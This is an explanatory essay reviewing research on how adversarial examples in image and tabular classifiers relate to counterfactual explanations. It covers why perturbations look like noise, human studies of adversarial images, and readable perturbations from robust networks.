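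The datasets were all tables with named columns, and the methods could change every feature, including those a real applicant could not. The comparison also counted everything the attacks produced as an adversarial example, without checking what the correct label for the altered person would be. It shows that the methods are closely related, but not whether the two concepts are the same.

### Visible and invisible changes

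Three cases help test the differences that researchers have proposed. In the first, a bank's model rejects an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.3501 but would have approved her at 0.3500. In the second, invisible noise makes a classifier label a cat as a toaster. The third is the sandwich from Woods and colleagues, in which a hole opens in the bun.

Wachter and colleagues saw two differences, one of which was that attacks use unsuitable distance measures. These spread tiny changes over many values, whereas a person needs a few clear changes. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, respond with the one-pixel attack, which changes a single pixel, often visibly, and usually makes the network give some wrong answer. The change is about as sparse as possible, but "this pixel should have been redder" still doesn't explain the network's decision.

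*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) distinguishes adversarial examples, which add imperceptible noise, from counterfactual explanations, which make meaningful changes. It limits this claim to attacks on undefended models, which often produce such noise. Invisibility is therefore a common result of attacking undefended models, not part of the definition of an adversarial example. The cat fits the paper's description, but the sandwich does not, although it also came from an adversarial search. The printed sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster doesn't fit either.

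The loan example shows the opposite mismatch. A clerk could easily overlook a change in the fourth decimal, but "at 0.3500 you would have got the loan" is still a good counterfactual explanation. It doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw, since any rule with a cutoff treats some nearly identical applicants differently.

### Plausibility

The other difference Wachter and colleagues proposed is that adversarial images do not come from a possible world. They took the idea of possible worlds from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. On their account, the cat image with carefully arranged noise is close to the original but lies slightly outside the space of real images.

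This requirement is usually called plausibility. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, call a counterfactual plausible if it very probably belongs to the distribution of real inputs in the target class. A refused applicant who follows plausible advice ends up with a credit profile like those of people who have repaid their loans. Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, meaning the counterfactual fits what the model has learned about the class, and from actionability, which rules out changes such as becoming younger.

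The words "in the target class" matter a great deal, because the noisy cat looks like an ordinary photograph of a cat but nothing like a real toaster, so it is implausible as a toaster. The sandwich is somewhat closer to real donuts, and the applicant with a ratio of 0.3500 may be entirely typical of people who repay.

It is reasonable to expect advice to be plausible, but counterfactual searches do not automatically produce plausible results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for input changes that would bring the prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid codes, the search changed one student's previous grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. When they adjusted the distance for how much each feature varies, the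 search gave an ordinary 3.5, along with a much lower exam score.

Attacks can take place in the real world. Browne and Swift note that researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier. An attacker may even prefer a plausible input, because it attracts less attention.

Choosing a counterfactual from the training data guarantees that it is realistic. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training example whose label differs from the model's answer for the input. This example may lie far beyond the decision boundary. The model might also give the same answer for the example as for the input, because the method selects the example by its recorded label rather than by the model's answer for it.

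Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also hide evidence of how a model behaves. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that one can generate plausible counterfactuals even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. A person who saw only the plausible ones would get the impression that the model is sensible. Whether people still predict a model's behavior better from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones is an empirical question.

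### The meaning of the features

Browne and Swift reject both of Wachter's differences and hold that the two procedures are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference lies in what the numbers in the input represent. People can reason about income but not about the redness of one pixel, so the same search produces a useful explanation when it changes income but not when it changes a pixel. A feature can explain a decision without being a legitimate basis for it. For example, a counterfactual showing that an applicant's race determined a hiring decision explains the decision and also gives a reason to reject it.

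For images, they suggest searching over a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels, if the units correspond reliably to human concepts. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". In 2020 they thought researchers were still far from interpreting units reliably enough for this.

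The philosopher Timo Freiesleben replies in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that attacks can also use meaningful features. If a bank's model happens to reward pets, an applicant who falsely reports two extra pets is attacking the model through a feature that anyone can understand. He adds that some researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using a network's internal concepts. In the sandwich example, too, the search adjusted individual pixels and produced a hole that anyone can recognize.

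Browne and Swift are right that a change explains nothing to a person who cannot interpret it. But interpretability is a condition for a successful explanation, the second of the four premises, and an adversarial example may or may not meet it.

### Purpose

Some researchers define an adversarial example as a counterfactual meant to deceive. Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions. In one of his examples, a postal service uses a classifier to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for each item that goes to the wrong address. An attacker could collect money by writing digits that the classifier misreads. If the postal service found the same images first, it could use them to learn where its classifier fails. The images and the classifier's answers would be the same in both cases.

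*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses adversarial attack techniques to produce counterfactual explanations for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. Earlier counterfactual methods for these networks mostly looked for links to delete. *ATEX-CF* also uses attacks to find links whose addition would have a large effect, and combines additions and deletions in one explanation.

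The purpose of the search affects which shortcuts are acceptable. An attacker who has no access to a model can train a copy, use the copy to find an adversarial example and try it on the original. If the example fools the original, it doesn't matter to the attacker how well the copy matches. Freiesleben considers using a copy risky for explanations, because an unfaithful copy can give a misleading account of the original.

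### The right answer

Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that gives the right answer for every input that has one. A search could still start from a handwritten 3 and find the most similar 9, which would be a counterfactual. But this classifier would never misclassify an input, so it would have no adversarial examples. The two concepts therefore differ, even if one algorithm finds both.

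This argument succeeds if fooling a classifier means making it give a wrong answer, which is how most researchers understand an attack. It also explains why plausibility seemed to separate the two concepts. When a counterfactual really resembles its target class, the new answer is usually correct, whereas the noisy cat doesn't resemble the class the model assigns to it and is misclassified.

The criterion is harder to apply to the loan. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions, which can be proved wrong, from decisions that themselves determine what happens. Nobody can check whether a loan refusal was correct the way they can check whether a picture shows a cat. Freiesleben accepts that an input without a true label cannot be adversarial in his sense, so the pair of applicants at 0.3501 and 0.3500 may fall outside the definition.

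Another difficulty arises when the original classification was wrong, as with the Cairn terrier that one network classified as a lighter. Suppose a faint perturbation made that network classify the photograph correctly. Freiesleben would not call the altered photograph adversarial, because it would no longer be misclassified. Yet it would reveal the same kind of fragility as a perturbation that changed a correct label to a wrong one, since the label would have changed even though the photograph still showed the same dog.

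The second, lesser difference Freiesleben proposes is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different answer, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes. He requires the closest input for a counterfactual because a more distant one can include changes that had no effect on the answer. Suppose the closest counterfactual for a refused applicant has a higher salary, and a slightly more distant input has the same higher salary and a different gender. Someone who saw only the more distant input might conclude that gender mattered when the model ignores it.

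That is a good reason to remove unnecessary changes before showing anyone an example. But a definition that requires the closest input is too strict, because searches on neural networks can rarely guarantee finding it. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give several different counterfactuals rather than only the closest one, and Freiesleben concedes that an input slightly farther away may still be a relevant explanation.

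Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by how far a search has progressed. They train models on counterfactuals that they generate during training. If a search reaches a set level of confidence in the target class, they treat its result as an explanation. They treat intermediate steps of the same search as adversarial examples and train the model to resist them.

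The most general recent theory of counterfactuals does not distinguish them from adversarial examples. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine properties that a method might have and derive five types of counterfactual from them. None of the properties concerns the true label, visibility or plausibility. Nearly all existing methods produce the weakest type, which Amgoud and Cooper call credulous. It guarantees only that substituting the new values into the particular input changes the model's answer.

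A stronger type of counterfactual explanation requires new feature values that rule out the original answer, whatever values the other features take. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can supply one for every input and every classifier. An adversarial example meets the conditions for the credulous type, so it gives no more assurance about other inputs than an ordinary counterfactual.

### A working distinction

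For learning about a model, the most useful way to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations is by whether the right answer may change. A person must judge that an adversarial example has the same right answer as the original input, whereas a counterfactual explanation may change it. This criterion is slightly looser than Freiesleben's because the model's new answer to an adversarial example need not be wrong, so the repaired terrier counts as one.

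By this test, the noisy cat is an adversarial example and the loan advice is a counterfactual explanation. The sandwich is an adversarial example as long as people would still call it a sandwich. If the search continues until they would call it a donut, the picture can still serve as an adversarial explanation. Adversarial explanations are counterfactual explanations in the broad sense, but not the kind researchers usually mean by the term.

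Most work on counterfactual explanations uses tables with features such as income and age, so people can easily describe what changed. Researchers also often choose plausible changes. Studies that find these explanations helpful therefore have not tested whether people can interpret a change spread over thousands of pixels, or learn from one that contradicts their expectations.

Plausible counterfactuals can also make a model's answers too easy to predict. If an edit turns a handwritten 3 into a convincing 9 and the model's answer changes to 9, someone who knows nothing about the model would have predicted that. The same person would have predicted wrongly if the model had answered 9 for an adversarial example that still looked like a 3. Success at predicting the model's answers to plausible counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence that people could predict its answers to adversarial examples.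 Failure may be stronger evidence that they could not. If people cannot apply what they learn from a clearly stated change in income to the next applicant, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a pattern of pixels.

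## Why most adversarial perturbations look like noise to people

The perturbations that a search finds against an ordinary image classifier usually look like faint static, even when magnified. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, in which an invisible change makes a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon". The change alters the network's answer, but people can't apply a description like "some static" to the next photograph.

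### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the power of such small changes with a sum. Suppose a linear model classifies a colour photograph of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the average size of its weights is 0.01. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only about 0.00004, but they all push in the same direction:

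150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

A class that led by five points would now lose, although no pixel has visibly changed. In general, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where ε is the change to each value, *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of values. The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays at ε however large the image is, but its effect on the score grows with *n*. In a 784-value black-and-white picture of a digit, the same step and the same weights would move the score by only 0.03.

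Random noise of the same strength barely changes the model's score because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than with adversarial noise. Adversarial noise looks random to a person, but the sign of each change matches the sign of the corresponding weight in the model.

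For a linear model, those signs give information about the whole model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether people could read them, using a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging perturbation for such a model is known exactly, and it raised the error rate to 99%. Yet a picture of the perturbation was not recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. This model was about as simple as an image classifier can be, so complexity cannot be the only reason people fail to read perturbations.

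Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Direct measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict that assumption. An input and its adversarial version usually lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network's output changed slope more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Adding up the effects of thousands of tiny changes still shows how they can matter together, but it doesn't explain why training produces networks that respond to these particular patterns.

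### An accident of the weights or a useful pattern

The search may find a pattern that has nothing to do with pandas or gibbons but happens to affect the network because training left it with blind spots. The other possibility is that the pattern helps to predict the right label in normal photographs, but people cannot see it.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that perturbations that look like noise to people can contain patterns useful for classification. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of the label times the feature is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for every input. A useful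 feature that is not robust is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can perceive it.

Their main experiment trained networks on images whose labels all looked wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different label for it, such as "cat".
2. Use an existing network to find a small perturbation that makes that network answer "cat".
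3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were accidents of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, one that chose the new labels at random and one that replaced each class with a fixed other class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection.

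| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is more convincing, despite its lower numbers. When every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify normal dogs as cats. The network scored 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in normal photographs of cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information about the new class can leak into the images and account for a small part of the accuracy.

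They also acknowledge that not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. A person looking at a patch of static cannot tell which kind of perturbation it is.

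Other researchers dispute what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, distinctive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the noise may be fragments of describable features, too small or scattered for a viewer to put together.

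### Interference between features

A newer explanation is based on how the network stores features. A layer with 20 units can represent more than 20 features if it stores them as directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference: activating one feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose the feature "gibbon" has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Raising one of those by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to "gibbon", but raising all of them by 0.1 adds 0.5. Normal photographs rarely activate so many overlapping features together, but an attacker can design a perturbation that does.

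Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They argue that superposition also explains why perturbations look like noise, because the attack nudges many features that share only their overlap with the target, and the sum of these nudges shows nothing a viewer could recognise.

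In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the angles between class directions to predict the best attack in an artificial task. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all class directions perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

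They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. A perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in score was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it was 0.16. The two-dimensional network classified 58.7% of normal images correctly, while the ten-dimensional network classified 89.3% correctly. The correlation rose again in networks without a narrow layer when a common training penalty made them use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

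In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. But the permitted perturbation was several times larger than any value a weak feature could take, so keeping them would have been of little use. Elimadi also cautions that the task only approximates real classification.

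### What the noise could explain

If a perturbation exploits an accident of one set of weights, a person could memorise the pattern and still have no basis for predicting how the model will classify another photograph. The perturbation may be useful to an engineer as evidence of a blind spot, but it does not show which features the model uses to recognise a panda.

If the pattern is useful, the noise shows something the model relies on, and an explanation that mentions only ears and fur is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as models rely on such features. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. It shows that networks can learn these patterns and do well with nothing else, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on them when ears and fur are also available.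 They favour changing the training so that the model stops relying on such patterns.

If the noise comes from interference, someone with access to the network could decode it without looking at the pixels. The result could be a sentence people understand, such as "This change also pushes towards ship and away from horse." But that sentence describes the network's internal directions, and nobody could work it out from the altered photograph alone.

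### Guessing the machine's label

Some psychologists have tested the assumption that people perceive nothing in the noise. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. In the first of eight experiments, participants chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time.

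For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that this says little about how well people did. In the experiment with 48 labels, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing with the network. They recalculated the results as average agreement:

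| Images | Task | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Synthetic patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Match a label to one of eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
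| Photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

How often people agreed with the network depended heavily on the alternative labels they were offered. A network had misclassified one synthetic image, a glowing orange curve, as a "volcano". Against random alternatives, "volcano" is an easy guess. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain a glowing orange curve. Over ten such images, agreement was 28.5% with alternatives chosen this way and 49.8% with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. They picked the alternatives by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is not a typical figure either. But the network had chosen "volcano" from 1,000 labels with over 99% confidence, so it was using something more specific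 than an orange curve.

They also generated new images of static that fooled two standard networks, and asked people which of three such images matched a label. Participants performed at chance overall, and did not do significantly better than chance on any single image.

Few of these images are adversarial examples in the strict sense. The synthetic patterns and the static never showed a real object, and the patches and textures are plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the panda photograph, even with only two labels to choose from. They report that participants improved with practice on the static. Participants might have learned to interpret it, but they could also have improved by ruling out images they had already used, because all eight stayed on the screen throughout that experiment.

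### Small shifts in human judgement

Two other studies, one before Zhou and Firestone's work and one after it, perturbed real photographs and looked for effects that people might not notice themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people. They built each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image roughly as the human eye does. The perturbations were large, at 32 of the 255 brightness levels. Participants saw each photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

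Participants made more mistakes on the adversarial photographs than on photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down, which suggests that poorer image quality was not the whole cause. In another condition, neither available answer was right. For example, participants might have to answer "cat" or "dog" for a photograph of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally gave the right class, so Elsayed and colleagues had influenced only their quick judgements.

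Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might be asked which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Their choices shifted towards the other picture when the question named the other class, so they were not simply picking the less distorted one.

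At 2 levels, participants chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the images chose that version on 85.3% of trials. If people guess whenever the perturbation has no effect on them, the perturbation determined about 4 of their choices in 100. The effect is real but tiny, and it grew with larger perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people responded more to perturbations from one type of network, whose changes tended to follow the edges of objects. That fits the idea that some of the signal lies in structure that human vision also uses.

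### Averaging over many models

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) made the noise recognisable by averaging perturbations from many networks. They used each of 270 networks to attack ten slightly noisy copies of the same photograph, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations. This mostly cancelled out the features peculiar to one network, and the result often had a clear shape, such as the outline of a shark.

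People shown the averaged perturbation without the photograph picked the right class out of 20 on 80.7% of trials, where guessing would give 5%. To compare averaged perturbations with those from a single network, Menn and colleagues used another network instead of people. It recognised 56.0% of the averaged perturbations from the same attack but only 5.5% of the single-network ones. The recognisable part also caused much of the loss in accuracy. Perturbing only the area of the object cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, whereas perturbing only the background left it between 61% and 69%.

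This is good evidence that perturbations contain more than noise, but it is less useful for explanation than it might seem. The shapes people recognised were those of the original object, inverted so that they cancelled part of it. A shark's shape in the perturbation shows that networks recognise sharks by their outline, but not why they gave the new answer. When Menn and colleagues aimed at a chosen class, recognisable features appeared only if the original and chosen classes were close. A hen pushed towards "cock" grew a larger, redder crest, but when a car was pushed towards "snake", the networks' changes cancelled each other out.

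Averaging also shifts the explanation from one model to what 270 networks have in common. Someone who wants to understand a particular model needs to know how it differs from what they would expect. If that model has learned a strange shortcut that the others lack, averaging will remove it from the result.

### Being nudged and learning the model

A perturbation can shift a person's judgement slightly towards "cat" without teaching them anything about the classifier. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the shift changes *f*ᴴ, the person's own view of what the picture shows, whereas an explanation has to improve *g*ᴴ, the person's expectation of what the model will answer. The person may not notice the shift, and would then have nothing to apply to another photograph.

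Zhou and Firestone's task comes closer, since it asks people to predict a model's answer. But one of their experiments suggests that participants reported what the images looked like to them, without reasoning about the model at all. A separate group saw the same synthetic images with the same 48 labels and answered the question "What is this?" Their average agreement with the network was 10.0%, compared with 10.1% for those who had tried to think like a machine.

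None of these experiments taught participants anything about a model before testing them. To show that people can learn from the noise, researchers would have to give one group photographs with the network's answers and perturbations, and give another group the same photographs and answers without the perturbations. They would then compare how well the two groups predict the network's answers on new photographs.

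## Training a model to be robust so that its adversarial examples can be read

The perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like static partly because the network relies on patterns that people cannot see. Training the network to be robust can make it rely on those patterns less. Changing a robust network's answer takes a larger perturbation, which often contains shapes and textures that people recognise. Woods and colleagues based their proposal for adversarial explanations on this effect.

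### Large perturbations of robust models

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes as one search inside another. For each training image, the inner search finds the perturbation within a size limit that most raises the loss. The outer search then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. After many rounds, the network has learned to give much the same answer for a training image and for every image within that limit of it.

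Tsipras and colleagues trained robust networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, then attacked them with perturbations mostly much larger than those in training. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations had an L2 size of at most 0.314, while the ones they displayed had a size of 4.7. Even these large perturbations looked like noise on top of the original picture when the attack targeted a standard network. Against a robust network, they brought out features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class. The search produced these features only by following the network's gradient towards a higher loss, without a picture of that class to copy. The researchers acknowledge that perturbations of this size can change what a picture really shows.

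Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the choice of permitted perturbations, which are changes that people ignore. A network that has also learned to ignore them has to rely on features that these changes leave intact, and people can usually see such features.

### A penalty on steep scores

Woods and colleagues wanted pictures like these from networks that are harder to attack, so they penalized how steeply the class scores change with the input. A measurement on a standard ImageNet network shows why this might help. A class score changed on average by 0.051 per unit of change in one input value, and a typical successful attack changed each value by 0.0033. Over 150,528 values, that could move one score by about 25 and the gap between two classes by about 51. The gap actually moved by 26.1, so the estimate is crude but of the right order. If the steepness were halved, an attacker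 should need to make roughly twice the change.

The penalty, which training adds to the usual loss, is

(ψ / *N*) · sum over all input values *j* of (∂*y*ₖ / ∂*x*ⱼ)²

Here *y*ₖ is the score of class *k*, *N* is the number of input values and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 1,000 extra gradient calculations per training image, so the method picks *k* at random. On CIFAR-10, one random class worked as well as eight.

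The score can be flat at a training image and still drop suddenly just beside it. Their most robust networks therefore combine the penalty with adversarial training, which searches for such drops. They also use a version of ReLU that bends gradually at zero, because a sharp corner makes gradients harder to control.

### A search for a visible change

To make an explanation, Woods and colleagues choose a class and a size for the perturbation, ρ (rho), on their scale from 0 to 1. The search then alternates between two moves:

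- While the perturbation is no larger than ρ, it changes the image in the direction that raises the chosen class's probability fastest.
- When the perturbation exceeds ρ, it shrinks the perturbation.

The result is a perturbation of size about ρ, concentrated on the changes that most affect the chosen class. The paper calls this a positive explanation. Running the same search in the opposite direction, to lower the class's probability, gives a negative explanation.

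An ordinary attack stops at the decision boundary, but in tests the boundary often lay too close to the original image for any features to appear. Even for the most robust CIFAR-10 network tested, most of the changes needed to reach the nearest boundary were largely invisible. The readable picture therefore usually lies beyond the point where the model's answer changes.

When Woods and colleagues raised ρ in steps from 0 to 0.2, new features appeared at different values of ρ. A feature in the final picture may have appeared only after the label changed, so it may have played no part in crossing the boundary. Running the model on the intermediate pictures would show when the label changed. The final picture is still useful because it shows which visible changes raise a class's score over a longer distance.

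### Reading a sandwich, a truck and a shark

At ρ = 0.075, searching from the photograph of a sandwich towards "donut" opened the hole in the bun, and searching away from "donut" made the sandwich less round. Searching towards "sandwich" exposed some filling, perhaps peppers or tomatoes, and the beginnings of lettuce, while searching away from "sandwich" smoothed the texture of the bun. These changes suggest that the network associates donuts with holes and roundness, and sandwiches with visible filling.

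Woods and colleagues also altered the photograph to raise the network's score for "horse". Legs appeared, and a textured area became something like a saddle. The network's original answer presumably did not depend on horse features, so a feature that appears in an explanation did not necessarily influence that answer. Its appearance shows that the feature would raise the score for the new class if it were present.

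They draw a stronger conclusion from a small CIFAR-10 picture of a truck that their network did not recognise as one. The positive explanation for "truck" added a gap between the cab and the trailer, and the network's confidence in "truck" rose sharply. They conclude that the missing gap was the main reason for the mistake. That is plausible, but they did not test the gap on its own. If they are right, the network should also have trouble with other trucks that lack a visible gap.

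In one picture that the network correctly labelled "cat", changing the image to make the network more confident in that label darkened the cat's body and almost erased its face. Woods and colleagues infer that the face had counted against "cat", perhaps because it was too small for the network to recognise. Few people would have guessed this, and covering the face in the original picture would test it.

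On ImageNet, pushing pictures towards "great white shark" added water more than anything else. Many shark photographs in the training data are mostly water, which is true of few other classes. Someone who saw these explanations might predict that the network would mistake other things in open water for sharks. Woods and colleagues don't report testing this prediction or the one about the cat's face.

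### The accuracy-robustness area

To compare networks, Woods and colleagues plot accuracy against the size of perturbation that an attacker may use. The accuracy-robustness area is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a classifier that ignores its input, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The shape is often close to a triangle. One of their networks is right on 68.4% of normal images and has no advantage over guessing once perturbations reach 0.07, so its area is roughly

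½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) ≈ 0.020

The exact figure is 0.0197. A network can have a large area because it is accurate, because it resists large perturbations, or both.

This area did not track the quality of the explanations well. Cars and trucks look alike, so a small change can turn one into the other even if the network has learned a lot about both. Woods and colleagues therefore added a second measure, in which the attacker must reduce the correct class's probability to chance.

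| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy-robustness area | Area down to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial training | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 |

The explanations from the standard network looked like static. Those from the network with adversarial training alone began to show features, but the pictures for "car" and "cat" hardly differed. Only the two networks with the gradient penalty showed clear features. To support the second measure, Woods and colleagues pushed one picture towards ten different classes and chose the most convincing result for each. They chose the result from the network with the largest area down to chance for seven of the ten classes, but they judged the results themselves and used only one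 picture.

On ImageNet, Woods and colleagues' best area was 0.0053, 2.4 times the previous best of 0.0022. The earlier result came from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Woods and colleagues write that they kept the same accuracy on normal images, by which they mean the same accuracy as the earlier robust network. Their own robust network classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 65.6% for their standard network.

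### The chest X-ray comparison with heatmaps

Another argument for adversarial explanations is that heatmaps are unreliable. Woods and colleagues trained a network to find lung nodules in 247 chest X-rays, then applied LIME, Grad-CAM and an adversarial attack to the same image. LIME highlighted patches that made little sense to them, while Grad-CAM highlighted the edge of the nodule, which seemed reasonable. The attack changed the network's answer with an invisible perturbation that overlapped little with either heatmap.

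Woods and colleagues argue that if a heatmap marked what mattered, an adversarial example would mainly change the marked regions. This doesn't follow, because Grad-CAM estimates which regions contributed to the present answer, whereas the attack finds the smallest change to the image that would alter that answer. A network could diagnose a nodule from its edge and still be easy to fool with a faint pattern elsewhere in the lung. The perturbation also came from an ordinary network, and Woods and colleagues themselves write that such perturbations do little to explain how a network works.

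Their comparison on robust networks is fairer. There too, the perturbations often fell outside the regions Grad-CAM highlighted. For the picture of the cat, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for "cat" and "truck" were almost the same, so they could hardly show what separated the two classes, while the adversarial explanations were clearly different. This supports the view that adversarial explanations contain more information than heatmaps, but it doesn't show that people draw the right conclusions from these explanations.

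### Who has judged the pictures

Woods and colleagues interpret all the pictures themselves. They report no test of whether other people would read the pictures the same way or predict the network's answers any better with them, and they write that a study with human operators is merited. In a summary of the dissertation behind this work, *sensory relevance models* (2019), Woods describes the explanations as having "a more obvious interpretation" than heatmaps, but again reports no test with readers.

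The closest they come to one is an interface for improving the training data. It shows a person an altered picture that the network confidently misclassifies, and the person says whether the picture still belongs to its original class, no longer does, or is unclear. Two of the paper's authors, Woods and Chen, did the annotating for CIFAR-10, one judging 730 pictures and the other 2,107. They agreed on 72 of the 106 pictures that both saw (68%).

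If two people who know the method disagree about a third of the pictures, it is often unclear whether a large perturbation has changed the right answer. The task also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because the annotators gave their own view of what a picture showed (*f*ᴴ in Chen, Feng and colleagues' scheme) rather than predicting what the network would answer (*g*ᴴ).

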